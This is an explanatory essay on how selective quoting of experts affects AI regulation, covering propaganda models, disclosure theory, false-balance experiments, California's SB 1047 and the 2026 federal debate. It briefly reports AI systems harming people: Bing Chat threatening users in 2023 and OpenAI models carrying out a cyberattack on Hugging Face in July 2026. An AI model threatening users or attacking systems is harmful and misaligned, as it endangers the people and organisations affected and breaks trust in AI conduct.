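For ten patients, adding the chances of zero to four successes gives about 17%. For 100 patients, the chance that fewer than half are successes is under 2%. A research community with 1,000 patients to study will therefore give the propagandist far more misleading results to quote if it divides them into small groups.

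| Patients in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 17% | 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Under one in a billion | Practically none |

Small studies would do little damage if policymakers saw them all, since the other 83 ten-patient studies would outweigh the 17. Selection can reverse this. Suppose that 20 scientists each treat ten patients per round, and that a policymaker listens to two of them to decide whether the treatment works 60% or 40% of the time. A typical study, with six successes, is 2.25 times as likely if the true rate is 60%, so two such studies multiply her odds in favour of 60% by about five. But the 20 scientists also produce an average of 3.3 misleading studies per round, and the propagandist sends her all of them, which divides her odds by about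 45. If she initially thought there was a 25% chance that the treatment works 60% of the time, she would put that chance below 4% after one typical round.

By the same arithmetic, she would slowly approach the truth if she listened to five scientists. Weatherall and colleagues found that policymakers were harder to fool when they heard from more scientists, when studies were larger, and when the difference between the treatments was larger. Hiring more scientists often made policymakers easier to fool if they listened to no more of them than before, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more flukes to choose from. A long scientific debate also helped him if his influence was already stronger than the scientists'.

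The propagandist can also pay for his own studies and publish only the ones he likes. In the model, his best plan was always to make these studies as small as possible. But when the scientific community was large and the question was hard, sharing other people's results was often more effective, and it is also cheaper and harder to detect.

Policymakers were misled partly because they counted the same result twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist's influence but didn't change the overall pattern. The model can't prove that this happened with tobacco, where politics and habit also slowed change, but it shows that the public can come to believe the opposite of what scientists know without anyone lying or doing bad science.

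### Why opinions are harder than studies

An expert's estimate differs as evidence from a clinical trial, so some of the model's lessons don't apply to it. In the model, misleading studies are wrong by chance, so their errors cancel out as studies accumulate. Experts read the same papers, attend the same conferences and persuade one another, so their errors may all point the same way, and agreement among ten of them may be much weaker evidence than ten independent estimates.

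An opinion also can't be called "misleading" when nobody knows the true probability. The expert who says 0.1% may be the only one of the ten who is right. A scientist can make a study more reliable by adding patients, but a forecast of extinction has no obvious equivalent. In the 2024 study, weeks of reading and argument barely changed either group's views.

So a policymaker who reads every study of a treatment can expect to learn whether it works, but one who reads every expert's estimate learns only what experts think. Knowing that would still stop a lobbyist from presenting 0.5% or 30% as the view of the profession. But it doesn't tell the policymaker what to do when the panel really is divided. The lobbyist also has an easier job than the propagandist in the model, because only one in six of the small studies pointed the wrong way, whereas four of the ten experts are below the 3% threshold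 and six are above it.

### Assuming the worst about silence

Although the policymakers in the model otherwise reason carefully, they make the mistake of never asking why they are seeing one result and not another. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, separately concluded that an audience that does ask, and is sufficiently suspicious, can force an interested party to reveal everything.

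Suppose a regulator knows that a company has estimated the risk of its product at 1%, 5% or 20%, but doesn't know which. The company may withhold the estimate but can't lie about it. If the estimate is 1%, the company will publish it, so the regulator can take silence to mean 5% or 20%. A company whose estimate is 5% will then publish too, so that the regulator doesn't suspect 20%. Silence can now mean only 20%, so a company with that estimate gains nothing by withholding it.

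Milgrom proved this for a salesman who knows many facts about a product and can hide any of them but can't misstate them. The salesman will never give a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would, because he could give the full facts instead, so her opinion is never too low. A rational buyer who understands how salesmen behave also won't be too optimistic on average. Since her opinion is never too low and is right on average, it must always be right, so the salesman has hidden nothing that matters to her.

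This argument depends on conditions that often fail. Two of them, according to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), are that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience knows the speaker has the information. If the audience can't tell whether a company ran a test, the company can stay silent without looking guilty. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) examines another case, in which speakers may keep quiet because they don't know what their audience would like to hear. And according to Gao's *Essays on Communication and Signaling* (2024), a speaker with a large dataset can benefit from leaving out some unfavourable observations.

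People are often not suspicious enough of missing information, either. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple version of the disclosure game. Players with information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players assumed the withheld information was better than it was, unless they got repeated feedback on how they were doing. A legislator judging forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 will get no such feedback.

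Lack of time is the failure most relevant to a public hearing. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no more favourable than the least favourable one she has heard. In the invented panel, a regulator who knows that there are ten experts and hears estimates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% from the rule's opponents should assume that the other seven said 1% or more. That is correct, but she still can't tell whether any of those seven estimates reach the 3% threshold.

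Hearing from both sides helps. If supporters of the rule then present 15, 25 and 50%, the regulator can work out that the four missing estimates lie between 1% and 15%, but the panel's median could still be anywhere in that range, on either side of the threshold. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary for bringing out the truth if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is generally not sufficient otherwise. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite Milgrom and Roberts's more hopeful result, that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. But in a debate between people who say 0.1% and people who say 50%, perhaps nobody wants to publicise an estimate of 5%.

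A regulator hardly needs this theory for published surveys, because it can ask any witness who quotes a figure for the full distribution, or look it up. The theory is more useful for information that only companies have, such as the results of their own safety tests. The law review article *Seeking Truth for Power* points out that regulators need accurate information that firms would prefer to keep private. A regulator that treats an unreported test as a failed one gives firms a reason to report, provided it can find out which tests they ran.

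### Quoting one expert from each side

Journalists often cover disagreement by quoting one expert from each side. Weatherall and colleagues tested a version of this habit by replacing their propagandist with a journalist who, in each round, passed on one result in favour of the new treatment and one against. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. The balanced journalist never did better than one who picked two results at random, and often did worse.

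One remedy is to quote both sides and say how many experts are on each. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) tested whether that is enough. He began with films, because film critics' opinions are easy to count. He chose five films that critics agreed were good and five that divided them. American volunteers recruited online saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review, but not its title, and guessed its overall score out of 100. Some of them also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative, labelled as such.

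People who also read the two clashing quotations did slightly worse at telling the good films from the mediocre ones. Koehler ran this experiment three times, with 195, 300 and 301 people before he excluded those who seemed not to be paying attention. The effect was largest in the third round, when participants had to rate each quotation before guessing. In that round, people who saw only the counts gave the good films an average of 88.9, while people who also read the quotations gave them 84.0. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. The quotations also made people think that critics disagreed more in general.

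His last experiment, which was closer to policy, used the University of Chicago's regular polls of a panel of leading American economists. He showed each of 393 people one statement and the percentage of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
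| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. For the first two statements, these participants thought there was clearly less agreement among the economists than those who saw only the percentages did, and they were less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Two short comments partly offset the effect of a table showing a majority of 93 to 2. For the statements that divided economists, the comments made little difference.

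The order of the comments also affected readers' ratings of whether there was enough agreement to guide policy. The average rating was 3.25 out of 5 when the economist who agreed came first and 2.87 when the economist who disagreed came first.

The effects in the film experiments were small, and one of the three measures of agreement in the economics experiment showed no significant effect by itself. The participants were anonymous members of the public paid a few cents, and may not behave like legislators with staff and a month to prepare. On the other hand, Koehler gave them exact figures on the same screen as the quotations, which news reports rarely do. Emphasising the consensus can still help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which a statement that climate experts broadly agree reduced the weight readers gave to people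 who deny climate change.

The last two rows of the table fit AI catastrophe better, because experts are badly divided on it. Quoting one expert from each side is much less misleading here than it is for climate change, but it can still tell readers little about the estimates in between. Someone who reads only that one member of the invented panel said 0.1% and another said 50% won't guess that four of the ten gave answers from 2% to 10%. A vote count would not fix this, because the estimates are spread along a scale and don't form two camps.

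### When waiting is worth it

A regulator whose expert panel is divided may prefer to wait for better evidence. Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient is ill. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer proposed two thresholds for the probability of illness instead of one. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test first, because the result could change the decision and is worth the risk of the test.

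The same reasoning applies to the $6 billion rule. Suppose the regulator accepts the panel's median of 5%. Adopting the rule now prevents an expected loss of $10 billion (5% of $200 billion) for $6 billion, a net gain of $4 billion. The regulator could instead wait for a study and adopt the rule only if the result justifies it, but some of the preventable harm might happen in the meantime.

| What the study would do to the 5% estimate | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting, if no harm occurs meanwhile | Share of preventable harm that would cancel the benefit of waiting |
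|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the question completely | $4 billion | $9.7 billion | 57% |
| Move it to 1% or 9%, with equal chances | $4 billion | $6 billion | 22% |
| Move it to 4% or 6%, with equal chances | $4 billion | $4 billion | Any at all |

A study that settled the question would be well worth waiting for, because there is a 95% chance that it would save the regulator $6 billion. But waiting for a study that moved the estimate to 4% or 6% could only do harm, since both figures are above 3% and the regulator would adopt the rule either way.

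These figures assume the rule costs the same whenever it starts and nobody can recover the money. If the regulator could repeal the rule and get back most of its cost, acting early would look better. It would also look better if the harm were permanent and likely to come soon.

For forecasts of AI catastrophe, much of the available evidence may be closer to the bottom row than the top. Answering even the most informative question the two groups in the 2024 study found would barely narrow the gap between them. Research on a more specific question, such as whether a certain safeguard works, could affect the decision far more, because it might change r or C enough to move the threshold.

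Anyone who asks a regulator to wait should be able to name a result that would change the decision and say roughly when it will arrive, and those who say there is no time to wait should be able to say how much preventable harm is likely to happen before then. The date and the amount of harm are both estimates, and people can choose estimates as selectively as they choose experts.

### How to test a rule

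Before adopting a decision rule, a regulator can test whether it is resistant to selective quoting. From the full range of expert views, the regulator picks the witnesses an opponent of regulation would choose and notes what the rule would require. The regulator then does the same with the witnesses a supporter would choose. If the rule requires the same thing both times, it is resistant, at least for that group of experts and that number of witnesses.

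The rule "regulate if the witnesses' average is above 3%" fails this test on the invented panel when there are three witnesses, because the two sides can choose witnesses whose estimates average 0.5% and 30%. It passes with seven witnesses, because even the seven lowest estimates average 3.4%. If the threshold is 0.3%, three witnesses are enough to pass. Averaging is only one way to pool estimates, and it gives extreme answers a lot of influence. The regulator should also repeat the test with each side's preferred figures for C and r, and with each side's choice of who counts as an expert.

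A rule that gives the same result whoever testifies can still be a bad one, as "never regulate" and "ban everything" show. The regulator therefore also needs to check that the result can change when the experts stay the same and the facts change. FEMA's flood line does well on both tests because its result depends on measurements rather than on which experts testify.

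## Using disagreement to delay AI regulation

People who want to postpone AI regulation usually argue that experts disagree, that the feared harm hasn't happened, that AI adds little to existing dangers, or that nobody can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe. Any of these arguments can be sincere, and sometimes they are correct. Several came up in California in 2024, when the state nearly enacted the first American law requiring AI companies to test their largest models for dangerous abilities.

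### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener published an outline of Senate Bill 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As Wiener explained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down a power grid. If they found it, they would have had to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. They would also have needed a way to shut down any model still in their possession.

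The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers, set up a state board to oversee the largest models, and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It did not require a licence or permission to train or release a model.

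The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Both sides had eminent experts. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, supported the bill with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought the risks likely and serious enough to justify safety testing.

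Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed California's SB 1047 in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). She objected that the bill would make a model's original developer liable when someone else misused the model. Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that this didn't match his understanding of the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also lists Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among the critics.

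Other opponents included Google and Mozilla. Mozilla's president told Roll Call that he wanted AI regulation but feared SB 1047 would drive out people who build on open models, which anyone can download and modify (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). A count of experts for and against the bill would have been a poor guide to what they thought of the risk, because some opponents objected to how it handled liability or open models.

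Supporters of the bill also chose which experts to cite. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi told the bill's critics in Congress to listen first to the people who laid the field's foundations, and named Bengio and Hinton. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both of them, also fits that description.

### "There is no consensus"

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, made the clearest use of this argument. On 15 August, she and seven other House Democrats wrote to Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly about "significant disagreement within the AI safety field of scope, taxonomies, and definitions" and concluded that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a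 restrictive law.

That conclusion doesn't follow from a disagreement about definitions. Seismologists can argue about how to classify earthquakes and still agree that a school needs stronger walls. Lofgren and Eshoo didn't cite any disagreement about whether an advanced model could help someone build a weapon, and they didn't mention anyone's estimate of the risk.

Their point about testing was stronger, because a company can't confidently comply with a duty to test its models if nobody knows which tests are good enough. Lofgren had complained that the bill relied on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. Wiener answered that NIST had recently published a detailed draft, and that the largest developers had already promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do this kind of testing. He argued that lawmakers would never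 pass anything if they waited for the standards to become completely clear. Gandhi overstated NIST's progress by saying that it had released its guidance, without mentioning that the guidance was a draft.

The two representatives also drew on the expertise of their committee, which had held fifteen hearings since 2019 that focused heavily on AI risks. They cited one witness from those hearings, Emily Bender, whose testimony they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Neither one witness nor a letter from four professors can show what experts as a group think. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then cited Lofgren's objections in its own appeal to the governor, *Newsom Letter SB 1047*.

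Lofgren and her colleagues also described the bill as focused on "hypothetical existential risks". Wiener replied that existential risk was not its focus, and that it dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. Calling SB 1047 a bill about existential risk moved the argument to extinction, where its supporters were least likely to win agreement. Experts are much more divided about extinction than about smaller disasters. The median LEAP expert, for example, thought a smaller AI disaster more likely than not by 2050.

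None of this shows that Lofgren was acting in bad faith. She and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and computing cluster. They also welcomed an amendment requiring public reporting, because it would reveal more about the "true risks" of advanced models. Some of their objections didn't depend on expert disagreement, including that Congress should handle the issue and that controls on the physical materials for weapons would work better.

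### "Wait for evidence of harm"

Lofgren had made a different argument on 7 August, in a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or help create weapons, citing a single paper about the effects of open models. She argued that discrimination and misinformation, by contrast, were already hurting people, and asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

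No AI model had caused mass casualties, but a clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster is unlikely. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew safely nine times before it exploded. If the chance of catastrophe was one in 100 per flight, as NASA's engineers thought, there was still a 91% chance of nine safe flights in a row. If it was one in 100,000, the figure the managers gave, that chance was 99.99%. Nine safe flights were therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

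Wiener offered evidence about what models could do, citing news reports that AI was fast approaching a dangerous level of skill in biology. These included a tester's remark that the tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. Such evidence has the advantage of being available before anyone dies, but it is incomplete, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to get an attacker through the laboratory work.

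In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he also wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

His main objection was to the $100 million threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security, and that it would impose strict standards on harmless uses of large models. He wanted regulators to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This approach makes sense for an AI system that screens job applicants. It is less suited to the harms SB 1047 addressed, because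 someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask for it in an ordinary chat window. Wiener complained that the message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

The governor then announced that he would work with Li and other experts on the missing analysis, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). According to Fortune (2024), Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Anyone who dislikes the result of the analysis can easily use her interest in the outcome as a reason to reject it, even if the analysis is correct.

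The previous section suggested asking people who want to wait which result would change their decision and when it will arrive. Lofgren named neither in her letter to Wiener. Newsom named a study, but not a finding that would justify the law. The legislature had passed the bill by wide margins after hearing from experts on both sides, and Newsom vetoed it a month later with much the same evidence. He and the legislature seem to have disagreed about how much evidence was enough, and California had no rule for deciding that.

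In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The veto of SB 1047 therefore delayed some of its transparency measures by about a year, and its broader duties didn't become law.

### "Show the marginal risk first"

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds beyond those of existing computer systems. He wrote that the discussion so far had relied mostly on research questions and hypotheticals. Casper and colleagues quote him as an example of calls to delay regulation until there is more evidence.

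He is right that the risk to measure is the risk AI adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an engineered pandemic over some period is 1% without AI and 1.5% with it. Even a perfect AI regulation could remove only the extra half a percentage point, or a third of the total. In the formula for the action threshold, C/(rH), r is the share of harm removed. It would be at most a third, so the threshold would be at least three times as high as for a rule that prevented every such pandemic.

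Lofgren made a similar argument about open models. She cited a federal report on their risks that advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them for now. The report was good support for her objection to the bill's treatment of open models, but much less relevant to models that companies keep under their own control.

Regulators will have difficulty establishing marginal risk before they act. Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be somewhat speculative, so a regulator that insists on knowing it will wait until the risk is already present. Much of the evidence also comes from tests that companies run on their own unreleased models. Making regulators prove the marginal risk before they can require disclosure therefore puts the burden of proof on the party with the least information.

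The baseline for comparison can also shift over time. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the tools already on the market, ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% will together multiply it by about 2.6, although none looks alarming by itself. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every new model with the tools available on a fixed date.

### "The probability is meaningless"

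The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, but nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophe this way. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before there is proof. Casper and colleagues summarise them as advising policymakers not to act on speculative estimates.

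The surveys give plenty of support to people who cite expert disagreement as a reason to delay regulation. When rewording a question doubles the median answer, that answer shouldn't count as a measurement of risk. A regulator who put the 5% figure into a cost-benefit formula would be relying on it far more than the surveys justify.

But this objection applies equally to low estimates. If 20% is meaningless, so is 0.12%, and a government can't reject a rule on the grounds that the risk is too small. Someone who distrusts all such probabilities could look for measures worth having across a wide range of estimates. Such distrust is a good reason to avoid expensive rules that depend on one estimate, but a weak reason to delay cheap ones.

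It also had little bearing on SB 1047. Neither Newsom's veto message nor the four professors' letter gave a probability of catastrophe, and Lofgren didn't dispute one in her letters to Wiener and the Assembly speaker.

### The case for demanding strong evidence

Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and including Li and Narayanan, made the most careful case for high standards in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy", which leaves room for modest measures on weaker evidence. Some regulations are hard to undo. If a law stops companies from releasing open models, for example, small firms that depend on those models may close before anyone can repeal it. Good evidence also helps a government choose the right target, which was Newsom's concern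 about dangerous small models.

Bommasani and his co-authors proposed four milestones: a classification of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan for which policies to use under which conditions. Casper and colleagues think these milestones are easy to agree with but too vague to use. They point out that a public database of AI risks already existed when the proposal appeared, so the first milestone had arguably been reached by then. If nobody can tell whether a milestone has been met, opponents of regulation can always say it hasn't.

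Their larger objection is that the existing evidence is biased. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can easily find openly prejudiced statements in a model's answers, but subtle prejudice is much harder to detect and remove. Industry also pays for much of the research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

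A government that waits for evidence of danger before it requires companies to keep records may never get that evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report design flaws by email, because an opposing lawyer could later use those emails in court. A company that follows such advice will keep fewer records of danger unless the law requires them.

For this reason, they distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, and they propose fifteen process rules. SB 1047 combined both kinds. Its incident reports and audits would have produced information, while its duty to reduce dangers and its liability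 provisions went further. The two groups might have agreed on part of the bill.

The argument about bias shows that regulators shouldn't treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Companies have reasons to hide dangers, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, which makes some dangers look greater than they are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering too many models "practically negligible" compared with the many large risks of AI, but a sceptic doesn't accept that those risks are large. The case for process rules is more convincing if it depends only on their small downside, because people who think the risk is low can then support them too.

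Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess whether three calls for caution came from debates about tobacco, climate or AI. The AI quotation is from the eight Democrats' letter to Newsom, which said that the risks of something unnamed might "justify this precaution" but that current evidence suggests otherwise. Lofgren used almost the same words in her letter to Wiener, where she applied them specifically to open models and shutdown switches. With those details removed, her narrow objection sounds like a general refusal to act.

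Casper and colleagues make a more serious charge about conflicts of interest. They write that five of the article's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that it didn't disclose: Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. The ties included a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founder roles at World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which AI regulation might affect. In October 2024, the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues reply that this still doesn't disclose the conflicts, and they are right that a reader can't judge an interest that nobody names. But the charge doesn't apply to the other twelve authors, and some of the ties were public knowledge, as Fortune's report on Li's company shows.

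The two sides are also closer than the accusation suggests. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and one of his co-authors for discussions, and warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group.

### What news reports can show about corporate influence

In May 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon published a broader study of industry's role, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. It lists 27 ways companies may get regulators to serve industry instead of the public, including lobbying, funding research and playing down risks. The researchers found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

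The articles came from two sources. The team drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and three global AI summits. A search had returned 24,629 results, which the team narrowed by outlet, keywords and relevance to 181 articles before sampling. The two sets gave very different pictures:

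| Mechanism or argument | Share of 25 articles from the forum | Share of 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to industry jobs, or the reverse | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

Researchers deliberately filled the forum collection with articles about regulation and corporate influence, which helps explain why lobbying appears in them so often. The Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage, though they may miss lobbying that happens in private. They also leave out August and September 2024, when the fight over SB 1047 was at its height.

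Two people independently labelled each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for the other 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label if one of them still thought the evidence was too weak. For example, one annotator had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team later decided that this label should cover only explicit threats, so they removed it from the partnership. Discussion can correct mistakes, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could have produced a rather different count.

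Coding news stories can show which tactics and arguments journalists report, but not why someone used them. An executive who sincerely believes that a law will stifle innovation may give a reporter the same quotation as one who merely wants to protect profits. Some of the labels, such as "playing victim" and "ethics washing", imply a motive that an annotator can't see. Finding out about intent would take internal documents or testimony, as it did with the tobacco industry. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say that it doesn't measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation.

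The study also gives little evidence that industry relies mainly on expert disagreement. The team sorted the arguments used to justify corporate influence into eleven groups, none of which was about experts being divided over the risk. The closest was a rarely used argument that regulators should let the technology mature first. The most common arguments were about innovation, bureaucracy and national interest, so a rule for handling expert disagreement would not address most of them.

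### The federal debate of autumn 2026

By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were among those calling for federal action. In July, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in a 12 September essay calling for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Two days later, President Donald Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a "HOAX", ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

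This is flat denial. Trump wasn't citing experts who think the risk is small, so showing him that other experts disagree would not answer him. He also asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that could bankrupt them. They may believe their own warnings, or they may expect the rules to protect large companies from smaller rivals, as Lofgren and Eshoo had feared SB 1047 would.

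*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". This reverses the charge of manufactured doubt by accusing campaigners of manufacturing fear. Both charges are weak when the underlying question is open, because the money behind a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a more conventional case for delay. He told reporters that the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Only the first claim is about the size of the risk. Someone who put the risk at 10% could agree with the other two, which are about who should reduce it and what America would lose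 by doing so.

The closest thing to quoting an expert with a low estimate of AI risk was Trump's phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang was being interviewed on stage when Trump called, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang knows the industry well, but Nvidia's sales depend on its growth. Amodei and Altman also have commercial interests, so a legislator would learn little about expert opinion by comparing the views of chief executives.

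Republicans were not united behind the president. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted industry to take the lead, with Congress perhaps writing some of industry's rules into law later. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, also reported "no consensus", but they meant among politicians. Such a headline could easily lead readers to think that disagreement among scientists was holding up a law.

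The July attack was evidence of harm, though far short of the mass casualties Lofgren had discussed two years earlier. Since nobody had agreed beforehand which incidents would justify regulation, Amodei could treat the attack as a reason to slow down while Johnson continued to favour self-regulation. A pending bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have produced more evidence by having the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that included loss of control. Senators could support it without first deciding which experts were right.

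## Using high estimates to justify AI regulation

Supporters of AI regulation also quote experts selectively. Their best-known statistic is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI driving humanity extinct. The figure comes from a survey, but campaigners dropped several of the survey's qualifications when they repeated it.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. Of these, 162 answered a question about the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of the 162 gave 10% or more.

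On 9 March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin presented this result to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. They had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of digital technology. The first takeaway on the podcast page for their talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), is the claim that half of AI researchers put the chance of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI" at 10% or more.

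*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Upcarta's copy of an article by Mathias Sundin, says that the physicist Max Tegmark shortened the claim further in Time magazine by leaving out the loss of control. The NBC presenter Lester Holt was more careful in an interview transcribed in *Video Link*. He said that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which matches a different question in the same survey.

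| Version | Cause | Outcome | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question on control | Human inability to control AI | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | Half |
| Survey question on long-run effects | Machines that outperform humans at every task | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 48% |
| Harris and Raskin | Human inability to control AI | Extinction | Half |
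| Tegmark | AI | Extinction | Half |
| Holt | AI | An extremely bad outcome like extinction | Nearly half |

Harris and Raskin got the percentage and the cause right but left out disempowerment, and nobody knows how many of the 162 respondents had extinction in mind. A separate group of respondents gave a lower median, 5%, for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. Harris and Raskin left this out too, though AI Impacts had published the two medians one after the other. A quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%, an equally true statistic that an opponent of regulation could use.

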